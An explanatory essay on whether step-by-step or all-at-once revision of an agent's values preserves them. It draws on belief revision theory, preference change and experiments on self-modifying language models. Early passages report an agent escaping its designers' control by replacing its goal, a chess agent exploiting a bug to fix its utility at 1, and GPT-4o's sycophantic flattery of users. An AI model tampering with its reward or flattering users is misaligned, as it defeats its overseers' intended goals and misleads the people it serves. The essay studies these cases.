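# Does Revising Values Step by Step Preserve Them Better than Rewriting Them All at Once?

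## What is the difference between revising values step by step and rewriting them?

An agent is anything that chooses its actions based on what it prefers. People, companies and some computer programs are agents. An agent's values are whatever determines which outcomes it prefers, and some agents can change their own values in two ways. *Incremental revision* is a series of changes that each alter only part of the agent's values. A *wholesale rewrite* is a single change that replaces the whole statement, ordering or network that carries those values. It isn't obvious that incremental revision preserves more of the original values, though intuitively small changes should leave more intact than one large change. Relevant research comes from the logic of belief change, decision theory and experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots.

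The practical worry is about machines that can alter themselves. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an intelligent system that escapes its designers' control by replacing its goal with one that is trivially easy to achieve. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, however, that an agent has reason to protect its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still work towards it. An agent that accepts this argument still has to know how to change itself without losing the goal.

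### Where values sit and how an agent changes them

What can count as a change to an agent's values depends on the form in which the agent holds them. The simplest form is a list of sentences, called a *commitment set*. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave such lists to programs that write software. Each list was a few bullet points in an instruction file that the program reread at the start of every working session. One list recommended bold transformations over safe small ones.

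A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from better to worse and leaves open by how much. A *utility function* adds the amounts. In the version that Everitt and colleagues use, the function gives a number between 0 and 1 to the agent's history so far, meaning everything it has done and perceived, and the total is a sum over time steps:

total utility = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here uₜ is the number for step t, and γ is between 0 and 1, so earlier steps count for more than later ones.

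A neural network's values may exist only in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with no list or function to read them from. The weights make the network more likely to respond in some ways than in others. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, therefore treat a language model's values as hidden positions that show only in its answers. They ask the model fifty questions on a topic such as immigration, collect five answers to each, and use a second model to estimate how likely each answer is to support, oppose or stay neutral. The three average probabilities are the model's "value" on that topic.

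An agent can carry values in more than one place, so whether a revision is wholesale always depends on which place is meant. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation begins. A model that deletes its whole prompt and writes another has rewritten the prompt wholesale, but its weights are unchanged. Stroganov stresses that the weights and the provider's hidden defaults form a base that the experimenter can neither see nor control.

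Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can modify itself. It can change its *policy*, the rule that determines its next action from its history, or it can change its utility function, which alters its later choices indirectly and may also alter how it evaluates the results. Ordinary learning is neither, because a program that improves at a game by a fixed learning rule follows a single policy in this sense, even while its moves change. For any policy of an ordinary agent, someone can write down a utility function that the policy maximises, such as one that assigns the maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy would pick. An observer who sees new behaviour therefore cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the agent has changed its utility function or only its policy.

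Developers who retrain a network change it from outside, which is not self-modification strictly speaking. The question of what survives is the same.

### Four things that vary separately

"Step by step or all at once" sounds like a single contrast, but it bundles together:

- the size of each step
- the number of steps
- the rule that picks what to give up when something has to go
- the distance between the values at the start and the values at the end

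Size and number put a ceiling on distance and do no more than that. Write V₀ for the original values, Vₙ for the values after n changes, and d for some measure of how far apart two sets of values lie. If d behaves as distances normally do, then

d(V₀, Vₙ) ≤ d(V₀, V₁) + d(V₁, V₂) + … + d(Vₙ₋₁, Vₙ).

Suppose we measure the difference between an agent's original and final values on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). A hundred revisions of 0.01 each may cancel out and return the agent to its original values, add up until nothing of those values is left, or end anywhere in between. A single rewrite can also end anywhere on the scale, including at 0 if the agent discards its list of commitments and writes the same commitments in new words.

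Revising step by step and rewriting can also produce the same values. An agent that replaces ten commitments, one each month, ends up with the same list as an agent that replaces all ten in an afternoon, provided they pick the same replacements. The slower agent has nine chances to stop along the way. But by the sixth month, half of the commitments it uses to judge the next change are already new, while the faster agent can judge the whole replacement by its original ten.

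The rule for choosing what to give up matters even when the number and size of the steps stay fixed. Suppose an agent that dispatches delivery vans holds "keep every promise" and "put nobody in danger", then finds that it has promised a delivery along a flooded road. It can restore consistency by giving up either principle. If the same conflict keeps coming back in new forms, a dispatcher that always sacrifices safety and one that always sacrifices promises will take equally many steps of equal size but end up very different. The best-known rule is to change as little as possible. The philosopher W. V. Quine called this the maxim of minimum mutilation, and the AGM postulates of 1985 formalized it for beliefs.

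The size of a step depends on whether one measures the edit to the program or the change in values. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that sends its moves as text and whose utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and for winning. The agent discovers a bug that lets it send, instead of a move, a command that fixes its utility at 1 whatever happens. This edit of a few characters completely replaces the agent's values.

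In neural network training, by contrast, many small adjustments can add up to a large shift. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. Although each training step made only a small adjustment, the probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of the steps.

### What it means for values to be preserved

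Values can survive a change in three senses. The agent may still hold the same *commitments*. It may still make the *choices* its original version would have made in the same situation. Or the *outcomes* may still be good by the original values, whatever the agent now thinks of them.

A revision can preserve one of these and lose another. Suppose the dispatcher keeps the sentence "put nobody in danger" but narrows "danger" to injuries likely to end in a lawsuit. The sentence is intact, but the dispatcher now sends vans out on icy roads that would once have made it keep them in the depot. Suppose instead that it replaces the sentence with a table of roads and weather conditions that reproduces every decision it would have made anyway. The commitment is gone, but the choices are the same. Or suppose it has a standing rule to use the coast road because it thought that road was safe, and accident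 records show that the inland road is safer. Keeping the rule would preserve both the commitment and the choices, but more people would get hurt than if the dispatcher dropped it.

The test of outcomes has to judge results by the original values. The chess agent's new utility function will always give it a perfect score, however badly it plays, so only the old function can show a loss.

Experiments so far mostly measure commitments or choices. Stroganov found that honesty, clarity and curiosity kept reappearing in the prompts that models wrote for themselves, in one run through more than a hundred rewrites, but notes that this finding concerns the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. Bhatia and colleagues measure answers, which are at least a kind of choice. Liang and colleagues scored the software that their agents produced. When they let the agents revise their own value lists,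 the gaps in performance between lists narrowed because the best performers declined and the worst improved. This result is about outcomes, but they were judged by task score, not by the values on the original list. The same pattern could appear whether an agent had abandoned its list or found a better reading of it.

### Drift and forgetting

Drift and forgetting are different ways of describing the loss of values. *Drift* is gradual movement away from the starting point, by steps that may each be small. *Forgetting* is the loss of earlier knowledge or behaviour as a side effect of learning something new. Researchers call severe cases in neural networks catastrophic forgetting. One process can be both, since drift refers to the path of the change and forgetting to its cause. But an agent that drifts may have a decent reason for every step, whereas an agent that forgets has no reason to give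 up what it lost.

Not all papers follow this usage. Bhatia and colleagues apply "value drift" to any shift in the values a model expresses during training, including fast ones. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) broadens "forgetting" to cover any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, default behaviour or reliability. This broader definition is useful because checking only for lost facts can miss other damage. After further training on legal material, one large Qwen model scored slightly better than before on standard tests of knowledge (up 0.4%) and of following instructions (up 0.7%), but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%.

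Drift also occurs without forgetting. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes systems of several language-model agents whose behaviour degrades as they work together over long periods. The models are not retrained and their weights do not change, so forgetting in the usual sense cannot be the explanation. The drift probably comes from context, because what the agents write goes into a shared memory, returns to them as input, and pushes their later behaviour further in the same direction. The paper calls this an implicit form of self-modification.

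### Rebuilding at sea, or from a plan

The step-by-step view draws on an image from Otto Neurath, an Austrian social scientist and a leader of the Vienna Circle of philosophers. In a 1932 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, he compares those who do science to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dry-dock. Neurath was arguing against the hope of founding knowledge on perfectly secure reports of observation. He held that no such reports exist, that scientists may reject even an observation when it conflicts with a theory, and that nobody starts from a blank slate. Applied to values, the idea is that an agent can judge a change to one of its values only by using the others, so if it discards them all at once, it has nothing left to judge with.

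This argument concerns how rebuilding has to proceed and doesn't guarantee that the ship will stay the same. In *Anti-Spengler*, an essay first published in 1921, Neurath (1973) already has the sailors replace each beam as they remove it, using the rest of the ship as support, and he says outright that the ship can come out entirely new. Gradual work keeps the ship afloat throughout but doesn't necessarily preserve its timbers.

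Zovko and Renić (2024) object in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor* that shipbuilders can replace a hull plank by plank only in a dock, never at sea. The objection has some force for software, because developers can put a program in something like a dock by halting it, copying it and testing the altered copy before they run it. Everitt and colleagues cite Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. This condition does not favour small rewrites over large ones.

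The case for planned replacement is much older. In *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes observes that buildings designed by one architect are usually better ordered than old walls that several people have patched for new purposes. He thinks the same of laws, and argues that Sparta prospered because one man devised all its laws to serve one end, even though several were strange and some were contrary to good morals. Values can likewise look sound individually but conflict with one another, and someone who inspects them one at a time will miss the conflict.

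Descartes applied this advice to his own opinions but not to states, which are hard to rebuild once overthrown and whose faults custom has softened. He proposed to discard all his opinions at once, then adopt better ones or restore the same ones after checking them against reason. In the meantime, he followed a provisional morality of three or four maxims, beginning with obedience to the laws and customs of his country, much as someone rebuilding a house needs somewhere else to live.

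A modern case gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company commonly tests many small changes separately and then combines them. Each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own, but by OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main training signal that had held flattery in check. Descartes would have predicted this fault in patchwork. Yet OpenAI had also tested the combined model before launch and still missed the problem. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had good results, and the company launched the update although some of its expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off.

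## How does belief revision theory define the smallest sufficient change?

Quine's maxim of minimum mutilation began as a remark about how people repair their beliefs. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) compared all of a person's beliefs, from everyday facts of geography to pure mathematics, to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an observation conflicts with these beliefs, the person has to revise at least one of them. Logic alone doesn't determine which, because a prediction normally rests on many beliefs at once, and dropping any one of them would remove the conflict.

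In *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, Verhaegh illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravitation and gave up their assumption about the number of planets, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they eventually gave up Newton's law.

Quine held that people can keep any statement if they change enough elsewhere, and that no statement is immune to revision. But he also wrote that people have a "natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible". Someone who finds no brick houses on Elm Street gives up the belief that there are some, and a few related beliefs, but leaves the laws of optics alone. The phrase "maxim of minimum mutilation" comes from Quine's later book *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), as cited in Carlson's *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*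 (2015).

The maxim explains why people revise logic and mathematics last, if at all. Rejecting a logical law would mainly damage reasoning. People hold many beliefs only because they inferred them from others, and abstract theories connect with observation only through what they imply. Without the laws behind those inferences, much of the system would lose its support. Carlson argues that the generality of logical laws isn't enough to explain why people keep them. Someone could reject the law that every statement is either true or not true and still accept that Tom is tall or not tall, simply because Tom is tall. Reports of observation are also hard to give up, because they tie the whole system to experience.

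By the time of *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), Quine was treating logical truths as exempt from this kind of repair. A logical truth can be derived without premises, so if someone removes it from their beliefs, the remaining beliefs still imply it. Verhaegh argues that Quine did not abandon his claim that everything is revisable, since a person can still change the logic that makes the sentence derivable.

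Minimum mutilation was one of several criteria for Quine. The edges of our system of beliefs also have to fit experience, and its interior should have simple laws. These aims can conflict. Astronomers could have disturbed less of physics by keeping Newton's law and adding a special correction for Mercury, but physics would have been less simple. In 1995 Quine concluded that there was no hope of a mechanical procedure for choosing the best hypothesis, because nobody has a general scale for conservatism or for simplicity, let alone one for weighing them against each other.

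### The AGM model

A formal theory of conservative change is still possible without considering simplicity. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published one in *On the logic of theory change* in 1985, now called the AGM model after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied how legal codes change, and Gärdenfors had worked on conditional sentences.

In this model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, a set of sentences K represents what the agent believes. Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows logically from a set A. K is a *belief set* if K = Cn(K), which means that K contains all its own consequences. No real agent has worked out all the consequences of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi took the belief set to contain what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has noticed. That reading carries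 over naturally to a commitment set.

The delivery dispatcher with the flooded road can serve as an example throughout. Suppose that its whole commitment set follows from three sentences:

- p: keep promises
- h: do not harm bystanders
- t: tell the truth

The letters here must stand for sentences that can be true or false, so p stands for "the dispatcher must always keep its promises", and h and t stand for similar sentences. The set K = Cn({p, h, t}) also contains p∧h ("p and h"), p∨t ("p or t or both") and infinitely many other consequences. The dispatcher then learns that it cannot keep both p and h, written ¬(p∧h).

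The model has three operations. *Expansion*, K+φ, adds a sentence φ and removes nothing, so K+φ = Cn(K ∪ {φ}). *Contraction*, K÷φ, removes φ and adds nothing. *Revision*, K∗φ, adds φ and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent. Expansion would not work for the dispatcher, because its set would then contain both p∧h and ¬(p∧h). In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the dispatcher would be as committed to harming bystanders as to sparing them.

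### The eight postulates for revision

The AGM postulates, listed below in the notation of Aravanis (2025), *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, are conditions that any rational revision should meet. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in".

| | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| K∗1 | K∗φ = Cn(K∗φ) | The new set contains all its own consequences. |
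| K∗2 | φ ∈ K∗φ | The agent accepts the new sentence. |
| K∗3 | K∗φ ⊆ K+φ | The agent adds nothing beyond what the old set and the new sentence imply together. |
| K∗4 | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K+φ ⊆ K∗φ | If the new sentence doesn't contradict the old set, the agent gives up nothing. |
| K∗5 | If φ is consistent, so is K∗φ | The agent never ends up contradicting itself unless the new sentence contradicts itself. |
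| K∗6 | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then K∗φ = K∗ψ | The wording of the new sentence makes no difference. |
| K∗7 | K∗(φ∧ψ) ⊆ (K∗φ)+ψ | Learning φ and ψ together yields nothing that the agent wouldn't get by revising by φ and then adding ψ. |
| K∗8 | If ¬ψ ∉ K∗φ, then (K∗φ)+ψ ⊆ K∗(φ∧ψ) | If ψ is compatible with the result of revising by φ, learning both together also loses nothing from that result. |

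Aravanis calls minimal change the core idea behind all these postulates, a common reading that the philosopher Hans Rott has attacked. The idea is easiest to see in K∗3 and K∗4. If the dispatcher learns something consistent with its existing commitments, such as a new duty to pay its drivers weekly, the two postulates together make revision the same as expansion. The dispatcher keeps p, h and t and adds the new duty with its consequences.

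When new information conflicts with the dispatcher's beliefs, the expanded set contains every sentence, so K∗3 excludes nothing, and K∗4 doesn't apply. K∗2 and K∗5 require the dispatcher to accept ¬(p∧h) and stay consistent, so she must give up at least one of p and h, but the two postulates don't determine which.

The last two postulates, K∗7 and K∗8, link the agent's responses to different inputs. Suppose the dispatcher would respond to ¬(p∧h) by dropping p and keeping h and t, and would then have no view on weekly pay. If it learns about the flooded road and the weekly pay in the same message, the postulates require it to still drop p and keep h and t.

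K∗2, or *success*, is the most disputed of the six basic postulates for revision. An agent might reasonably find some sentences so implausible that nothing could make it accept them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several alternatives, including Makinson's "screened revision" of 1997, in which the agent rejects any input that conflicts with a protected core of its beliefs. A dispatcher with both p and h in the core would refuse to believe that they conflict.

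### Why the smallest loss is too small

Schulte (2002), in *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, points out that nobody has found a generally satisfactory way to measure the distance between the old set and each candidate, which we would need in order to choose the nearest. A change can also involve both losses and additions, and reducing one tends to increase the other. For example, the dispatcher could keep h and t and conclude that p is false, or suspend judgment on both p and h, keeping only t and the knowledge that p and h can't both be true. The second option adds less, because it doesn't commit the dispatcher to ¬p, but it loses h.

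Belief revision theorists mostly treat losses as the worse of the two. But an agent that cares only about avoiding losses forms opinions on matters unrelated to what it has learned. Let c be any sentence on which the dispatcher has no view, say "give a tenth of profits to charity". Because K contains p∧h, it also contains two weaker sentences, "(p∧h) or c" and "(p∧h) or not c". Once the dispatcher accepts ¬(p∧h), the first implies c and the second implies ¬c. To stay consistent it must give up one of them, and to avoid unnecessary loss it must keep the other. Learning that a road has flooded therefore leaves it with a firm opinion about charity. The same happens with every other question on which it had no view, so, as Schulte notes, the agent ends up with a complete theory, one that settles every question its language can express.

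Alchourrón and colleagues avoided this result with a more moderate rule for contraction. To remove φ, the agent considers the largest subsets of K that don't imply φ, selects the best of them and keeps only what they share. If it always selects one subset, the charity problem returns. If it selects several, it gives up more than necessary but avoids choosing arbitrarily between equally good options.

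Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, describe the smallest sufficient change as a compromise between two principles. The agent should keep its losses to a minimum (economy) and treat equally good things equally (indifference). In their view, the AGM model already departs from pure economy. The smallest sufficient change in this theory is therefore a small loss that the agent's own preferences among the alternatives can justify, rather than the smallest possible loss.

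Contraction also gives a recipe for revision, which Gärdenfors named the *Levi identity* after Isaac Levi:

K∗φ = (K÷¬φ) + φ

To avoid a contradiction, the agent first gives up the negation of the new sentence φ, then adds φ. In the dispatcher's case, φ is ¬(p∧h), so the dispatcher contracts by p∧h, which is equivalent to ¬φ, and then expands by ¬(p∧h). All the difficulty is in the first step, where the dispatcher decides what to give up.

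### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should settle this with a ranking of its sentences by how reluctant it is to give them up. He called it *epistemic entrenchment*. A sentence is more entrenched if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, so an agent should normally give up a single factual statement before it gives up a law of nature. This resembles Quine's distinction between the edge of the fabric and the centre, but now the ordering has exact rules. Write φ ≤ ψ for "φ is at most as entrenched as ψ" and φ < ψ for "φ is less entrenched than ψ". The five conditions are:

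- *Transitivity:* if φ ≤ ψ and ψ ≤ χ, then φ ≤ χ.
- *Dominance:* if φ implies ψ, then φ ≤ ψ. An agent can't give up ψ and keep φ, so ψ must be at least as hard to give up.
- *Conjunctiveness:* either φ ≤ φ∧ψ or ψ ≤ φ∧ψ. To give up "φ and ψ", it is enough to give up one half, so the whole is at least as entrenched as its weaker half.
- *Minimality:* if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly those at the bottom of the ordering.
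- *Maximality:* only logical truths are at the top.

Maximality protects logic even more strongly than Quine did. He allowed that scientists might one day change their logic, but the AGM model holds the consequence operation Cn fixed, and no AGM contraction can remove a sentence that follows from no premises.

Gärdenfors and Makinson used the ordering to define contraction. A sentence ψ survives contraction by φ if and only if ψ was in K and either φ < φ∨ψ or φ is a tautology, meaning a logical truth. Contracting by a tautology changes nothing, because the agent can't give it up. Otherwise, the test compares φ with φ∨ψ rather than with ψ, because an agent that gives up φ has to take seriously the possibility that φ is false, and what matters is whether ψ still holds in the most plausible cases where φ is false. The sentence φ∨ψ is false only when φ and ψ are both false, so if the agent is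 more attached to φ∨ψ than to φ, it finds it harder to believe that both are false than that φ is false.

Now suppose that the dispatcher is less attached to its promises than to the safety of bystanders, so p < h. It has to contract by p∧h. Dominance makes p∧h at most as entrenched as p, and conjunctiveness makes it at least as entrenched as p or h. It can't be as entrenched as h, since h is above p. So p∧h has exactly the same entrenchment as p, and each commitment can go through the rule in turn:

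1. For p, the rule looks at (p∧h)∨p, which is logically equivalent to p. This is no more entrenched than p∧h, so p goes.
2. For h, it looks at (p∧h)∨h, which is equivalent to h. This is more entrenched than p∧h, so h survives.
3. For t, it looks at (p∧h)∨t, which is equivalent to (p∨t)∧(h∨t). By dominance, h∨t is at least as entrenched as h and therefore above p. So t survives exactly when p∨t is also more entrenched than p.

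The assumption that p < h therefore determines whether p and h survive, but not whether t does. If the dispatcher values truth above promises, t survives, because p∨t is at least as entrenched as t, which is more entrenched than p. If it values them equally, t's survival depends on how entrenched the sentence "p or t" is, and probably no agent has ever included that sentence in a list of its values.

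Rott's *Just Because* compares two ways to work out the entrenchment of such derived sentences from priorities among the basic ones. The more common way, which Rott calls positive, ranks a sentence by the weakest premise in the best argument for it. When p and t are on the same level, the best argument for p∨t is no stronger than the argument for p alone, so p∨t gets the same entrenchment as p. As a result, the dispatcher would give up telling the truth because of a flooded road.

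In Rott's "negative" way, a sentence's entrenchment depends on what an agent could still keep if it had to give the sentence up. To give up p∨t, the dispatcher would have to strike both p and t from its list, a greater loss than striking p alone. So p∨t is more entrenched than p, and t survives. Rott concludes that only the negative way suits contraction.

### Eight ranked situations

In an equivalent form of the theory that is easier to picture, the agent ranks complete situations instead of sentences. Each situation makes every basic sentence either true or false, so the three basic sentences p, h and t give eight situations. The most plausible situations, at rank 0, are those in which everything in K is true, and higher ranks are less plausible. For commitments, "plausible" means something like "acceptable as an account of what binds the agent".

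Suppose the dispatcher counts one point against a situation if p fails in it, one if t fails, and two if h fails.

| Rank | Situations at this rank | Fits ¬(p∧h)? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p, h, t | no |
| 1 | not p, h, t | yes |
| 1 | p, h, not t | no |
| 2 | not p, h, not t | yes |
| 2 | p, not h, t | yes |
| 3 | not p, not h, t | yes |
| 3 | p, not h, not t | yes |
| 4 | not p, not h, not t | yes |

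To revise by φ, the agent goes to the lowest rank that contains a situation in which φ is true. It then accepts whatever holds in all the φ-situations at that rank. With [φ] for the set of situations in which φ is true, this is

[K∗φ] = the lowest-ranked members of [φ].

The lowest-ranked situation that fits ¬(p∧h) is "not p, h, t", and no other situation at that rank fits it. So the dispatcher keeps h and t, gives up p, and now believes ¬p, which follows from h and ¬(p∧h).

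The two steps of the Levi identity are visible here as well. To contract by p∧h, the dispatcher adds the lowest-ranked situations where p∧h is false to those it already accepts:

[K÷φ] = [K] together with the lowest-ranked members of [¬φ].

That leaves it with two situations, "p, h, t" and "not p, h, t". Both include h and t, but p holds only in the first, so for the moment it has no view on promises. Adding ¬(p∧h) then rules out the first situation and leaves the second.

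The ranking also gives the entrenchment ordering. In this example, a sentence's entrenchment is the lowest rank at which it fails. That is 1 for p, t and p∧h, and 2 for h and p∨t. The value for p∨t is 2 because the most plausible situation without either p or t is "not p, h, not t", which has rank 2. Since p∨t is more entrenched than p, t also survives under Gärdenfors and Makinson's rule.

If only the situation "not p, h, not t" moves from rank 2 to rank 1, the new ranking might describe a dispatcher that finds it just as natural for promises and truth to fail together as for promises to fail alone. The entrenchment of p, h and t stays the same, but two situations at rank 1 now fit ¬(p∧h). Because t is true in one and false in the other, the dispatcher loses its commitment to truth along with its commitment to promises. Knowing how strongly it held each of its three commitments wouldn't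 have been enough to predict this.

These pictures provably match. For a language with finitely many basic sentences, Katsuno and Mendelzon showed that a revision rule satisfies all eight postulates exactly when some ranking of this kind generates it for each belief set. Adam Grove had earlier proved a similar result using nested spheres of situations around the ones the agent accepts. Contraction by an entrenchment ordering gives the same results as contraction by spheres. Both also match the method of selecting among largest subsets, provided that the agent selects by a transitive preference.

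These results don't determine which ranking an agent should have. If the dispatcher counted two points for a broken promise and one for an injured bystander, it would keep p and t, give up h, and still satisfy every postulate. The smallest sufficient change therefore depends on the priorities the agent had before the conflict. The theory also describes single revisions, and Aravanis notes that the postulates give little guidance on a sequence of them.

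### The dispute over recovery

Contraction has its own postulates, and the one that expresses minimal change most directly is *recovery*:

K ⊆ (K÷φ) + φ

If the agent gives up φ and then accepts it again, it regains all its earlier beliefs. For example, someone who stops believing there is a dollar in their pocket and then finds the dollar seems to return to what they believed before.

Recovery follows from the entrenchment rule. Suppose that ψ is in K. Then "if φ then ψ" is also in K, because ψ implies it. The sentence "φ, or if φ then ψ" is a tautology, so it is more entrenched than φ unless φ is also a tautology. By the rule, "if φ then ψ" therefore stays in when φ is removed. When φ is added back, the two together imply ψ.

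The main objection is that this leftover conditional often has nothing to support it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then reports that she had a child. The reader should now believe only that. Under recovery, however, the reader also regains the belief that she had a son and a daughter, although the novel was its only source.

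Values could come back in the same way. Suppose the dispatcher holds that it owes honesty to its customers, and therefore to someone. It then gives up the claim that it owes honesty to someone, which forces it to give up the duty to its customers. A year later it accepts a duty to be honest with tax inspectors. That implies that it owes honesty to someone, so by recovery the duty to its customers returns too, whether or not the dispatcher still has any reason for it.

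One solution is to use a *belief base*, a list of sentences that doesn't include all its consequences. The dispatcher's list never contained "if I owe honesty to anyone, I owe it to my customers", so nothing remains that would restore the duty. The bullet points that Liang and colleagues gave their coding agents were a belief base.

Bases also record which beliefs an agent holds independently and which it derives from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal politician, will vote for it. Abe's base contains both beliefs. Bob's contains the first belief and the belief that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her to vote against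 it. They started with the same belief set, so without bases, only a difference in their priorities could explain why they now disagree.

For closed sets, Rott and Pagnucco propose *severe withdrawal*, a form of contraction that doesn't satisfy recovery. The agent keeps ψ only if ψ itself is more entrenched than φ. In the ranking above, where t and p are equally entrenched, the dispatcher would lose both t and p when it contracts by p∧h. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a general form of this result as highly implausible. A scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but under severe withdrawal, giving up at least one of them would force her to give up the other too.

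The choice between these kinds of contraction matters less for revision. Rott and Pagnucco show that severe withdrawal leaves AGM revision unchanged. In the dispatcher's case, the severe version of the first step leaves three situations possible: "p, h, t", "not p, h, t" and "p, h, not t". Adding ¬(p∧h) rules out all but "not p, h, t", which restores the dispatcher's commitment to truth.

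## Can rules made for revising beliefs be applied to values?

Two of the three creators of the AGM model, Alchourrón and Makinson, worked on laws before beliefs. Their paper *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (1981) studies how an authority can remove a norm from a legal code, which lawyers call derogation. This is easy if the code states the norm once and nothing else implies it, but harder if the norm follows from several others together.

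Suppose a city's code says that every trade vehicle needs a permit, and that delivery bicycles count as trade vehicles. It follows that delivery bicycles need a permit. The council votes to end this requirement, but the code doesn't state it directly, so the council has to strike at least one of the two rules that imply it. If it strikes the first, vans no longer need permits either. If it strikes the second, every other rule about trade vehicles, such as a duty to carry insurance, also stops applying to delivery bicycles. Either way, the council can't restore the missing rule without bringing back the requirement. Belief revision theorists call what is left a *remainder*, and logic gives no reason to prefer one remainder to the other. Striking both rules would avoid the choice but remove more than necessary.

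A hierarchy can settle which of two conflicting rules to give up. If one is a national statute and the other a local bylaw, the bylaw goes. Entrenchment orderings similarly determine which beliefs to give up first. Part of the theory of belief revision came from work on norms, so the case for applying it to values is stronger than a loose analogy. But an agent's values may have no equivalent of the legislature that has the authority to repeal legal rules, or of the public ranking those rules usually have.

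### Hansson's model of preference change

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson published an AGM-style theory of preferences in 1995, with four operations. In *revision*, the agent comes to prefer one option to another. In *contraction*, it gives up a preference without acquiring the opposite one, as when the delivery dispatcher stops preferring the coast road to the inland road. *Addition* brings a new option into the comparison, and *subtraction* takes one out, as when the coast road collapses into the sea and is no longer an option.

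Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, illustrates revision with three restaurants. A diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, then samples two of the menus and comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Adding this preference to her old ranking would make it circular. Hansson's model treats the old ranking as a set of three pairs (Afghan over Bangladeshi, Bangladeshi over Chinese, Afghan over Chinese) and selects a consistent ranking that includes the new preference and reverses the fewest pairs. Moving Afghan to the bottom reverses two pairs, and so does moving Chinese to the top. Reversing the whole ranking changes all three pairs, so the model rules that out and leaves the other two options tied.

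Hansson's solution is to specify a set of preferences that the agent should change last. The model first minimises changes within this set, then minimises changes overall. If the set contains the diner's preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi, Chinese moves to the top.

It is less clear where the set should come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), Hansson argued that the kind of priorities used in belief revision don't suit preferences, because an agent can accommodate a new preference by moving either option. A diner who has found a better Chinese cook should move Chinese up, while one who got food poisoning at the Afghan restaurant should move Afghan down. Both now prefer Chinese to Afghan, but they need different revisions. Each new preference therefore has to come with information about what should move, whereas an AGM agent has its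 entrenchment ordering before it learns anything.

The smallest change also depends on what one counts. Suppose there are four options, ranked A, B, C, D, and the agent comes to prefer C to A. Twelve rankings are now possible. Grüne-Yanoff compares them by three measures, which disagree even about these four:

| New ranking | Pairs reversed | Options that need a new value | Total shift in value (scaled) |
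|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | 2 | 1 | 2/5 |
| B, C, A, D | 2 | 1 | 2/5 |
| C, B, A, D | 3 | 2 | 2/5 |
| B, C, D, A | 3 | 1 | 3/5 |

Grüne-Yanoff, like Hansson, prefers to measure a revision by counting the pairwise comparisons it changes, because that number best reflects the effort a revision takes. Working out a revision takes effort, and carrying it out can take more, since people often go on acting on appetites they have decided to give up. Changing little also preserves the results of past reasoning that the agent may have forgotten, and it keeps preferences fairly stable, which long-term plans and personal identity require. Effort is a weaker reason for a program that can instantly delete a line of its instructions, but any agent that makes long-term plans still needs fairly stable preferences.

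However, counting pairs ignores the reasons for the preferences. Suppose that the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef and serve similar food. The diner's reason for preferring Chinese to Afghan is probably also a reason to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, so the best revision may be the complete reversal that the model rules out. Grüne-Yanoff concedes that Hansson's set of protected preferences can't express a rule such as "if this preference changes, that one must change too".

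### Quine and White on moral evidence

Quine and Morton White disagreed about whether experience can correct a moral principle in a way similar to how a diner learns by tasting food.

Quine (1978), in *On the Nature of Moral Values*, regretted the "methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science". A scientist's prediction can fail whatever the scientist believes. People can observe an act that a moral code permits or forbids, but they can judge whether it is right only by the moral standards they want to test. Quine concluded that we can ask only for coherence among ethical judgments, while scientific theories keep some claim to match the facts. Alican (2021), in *Quine on Ethics*, divides Quine's complaint into claims about evidence, justification, truth and objectivity, and argues that all four depend on the role of observation.

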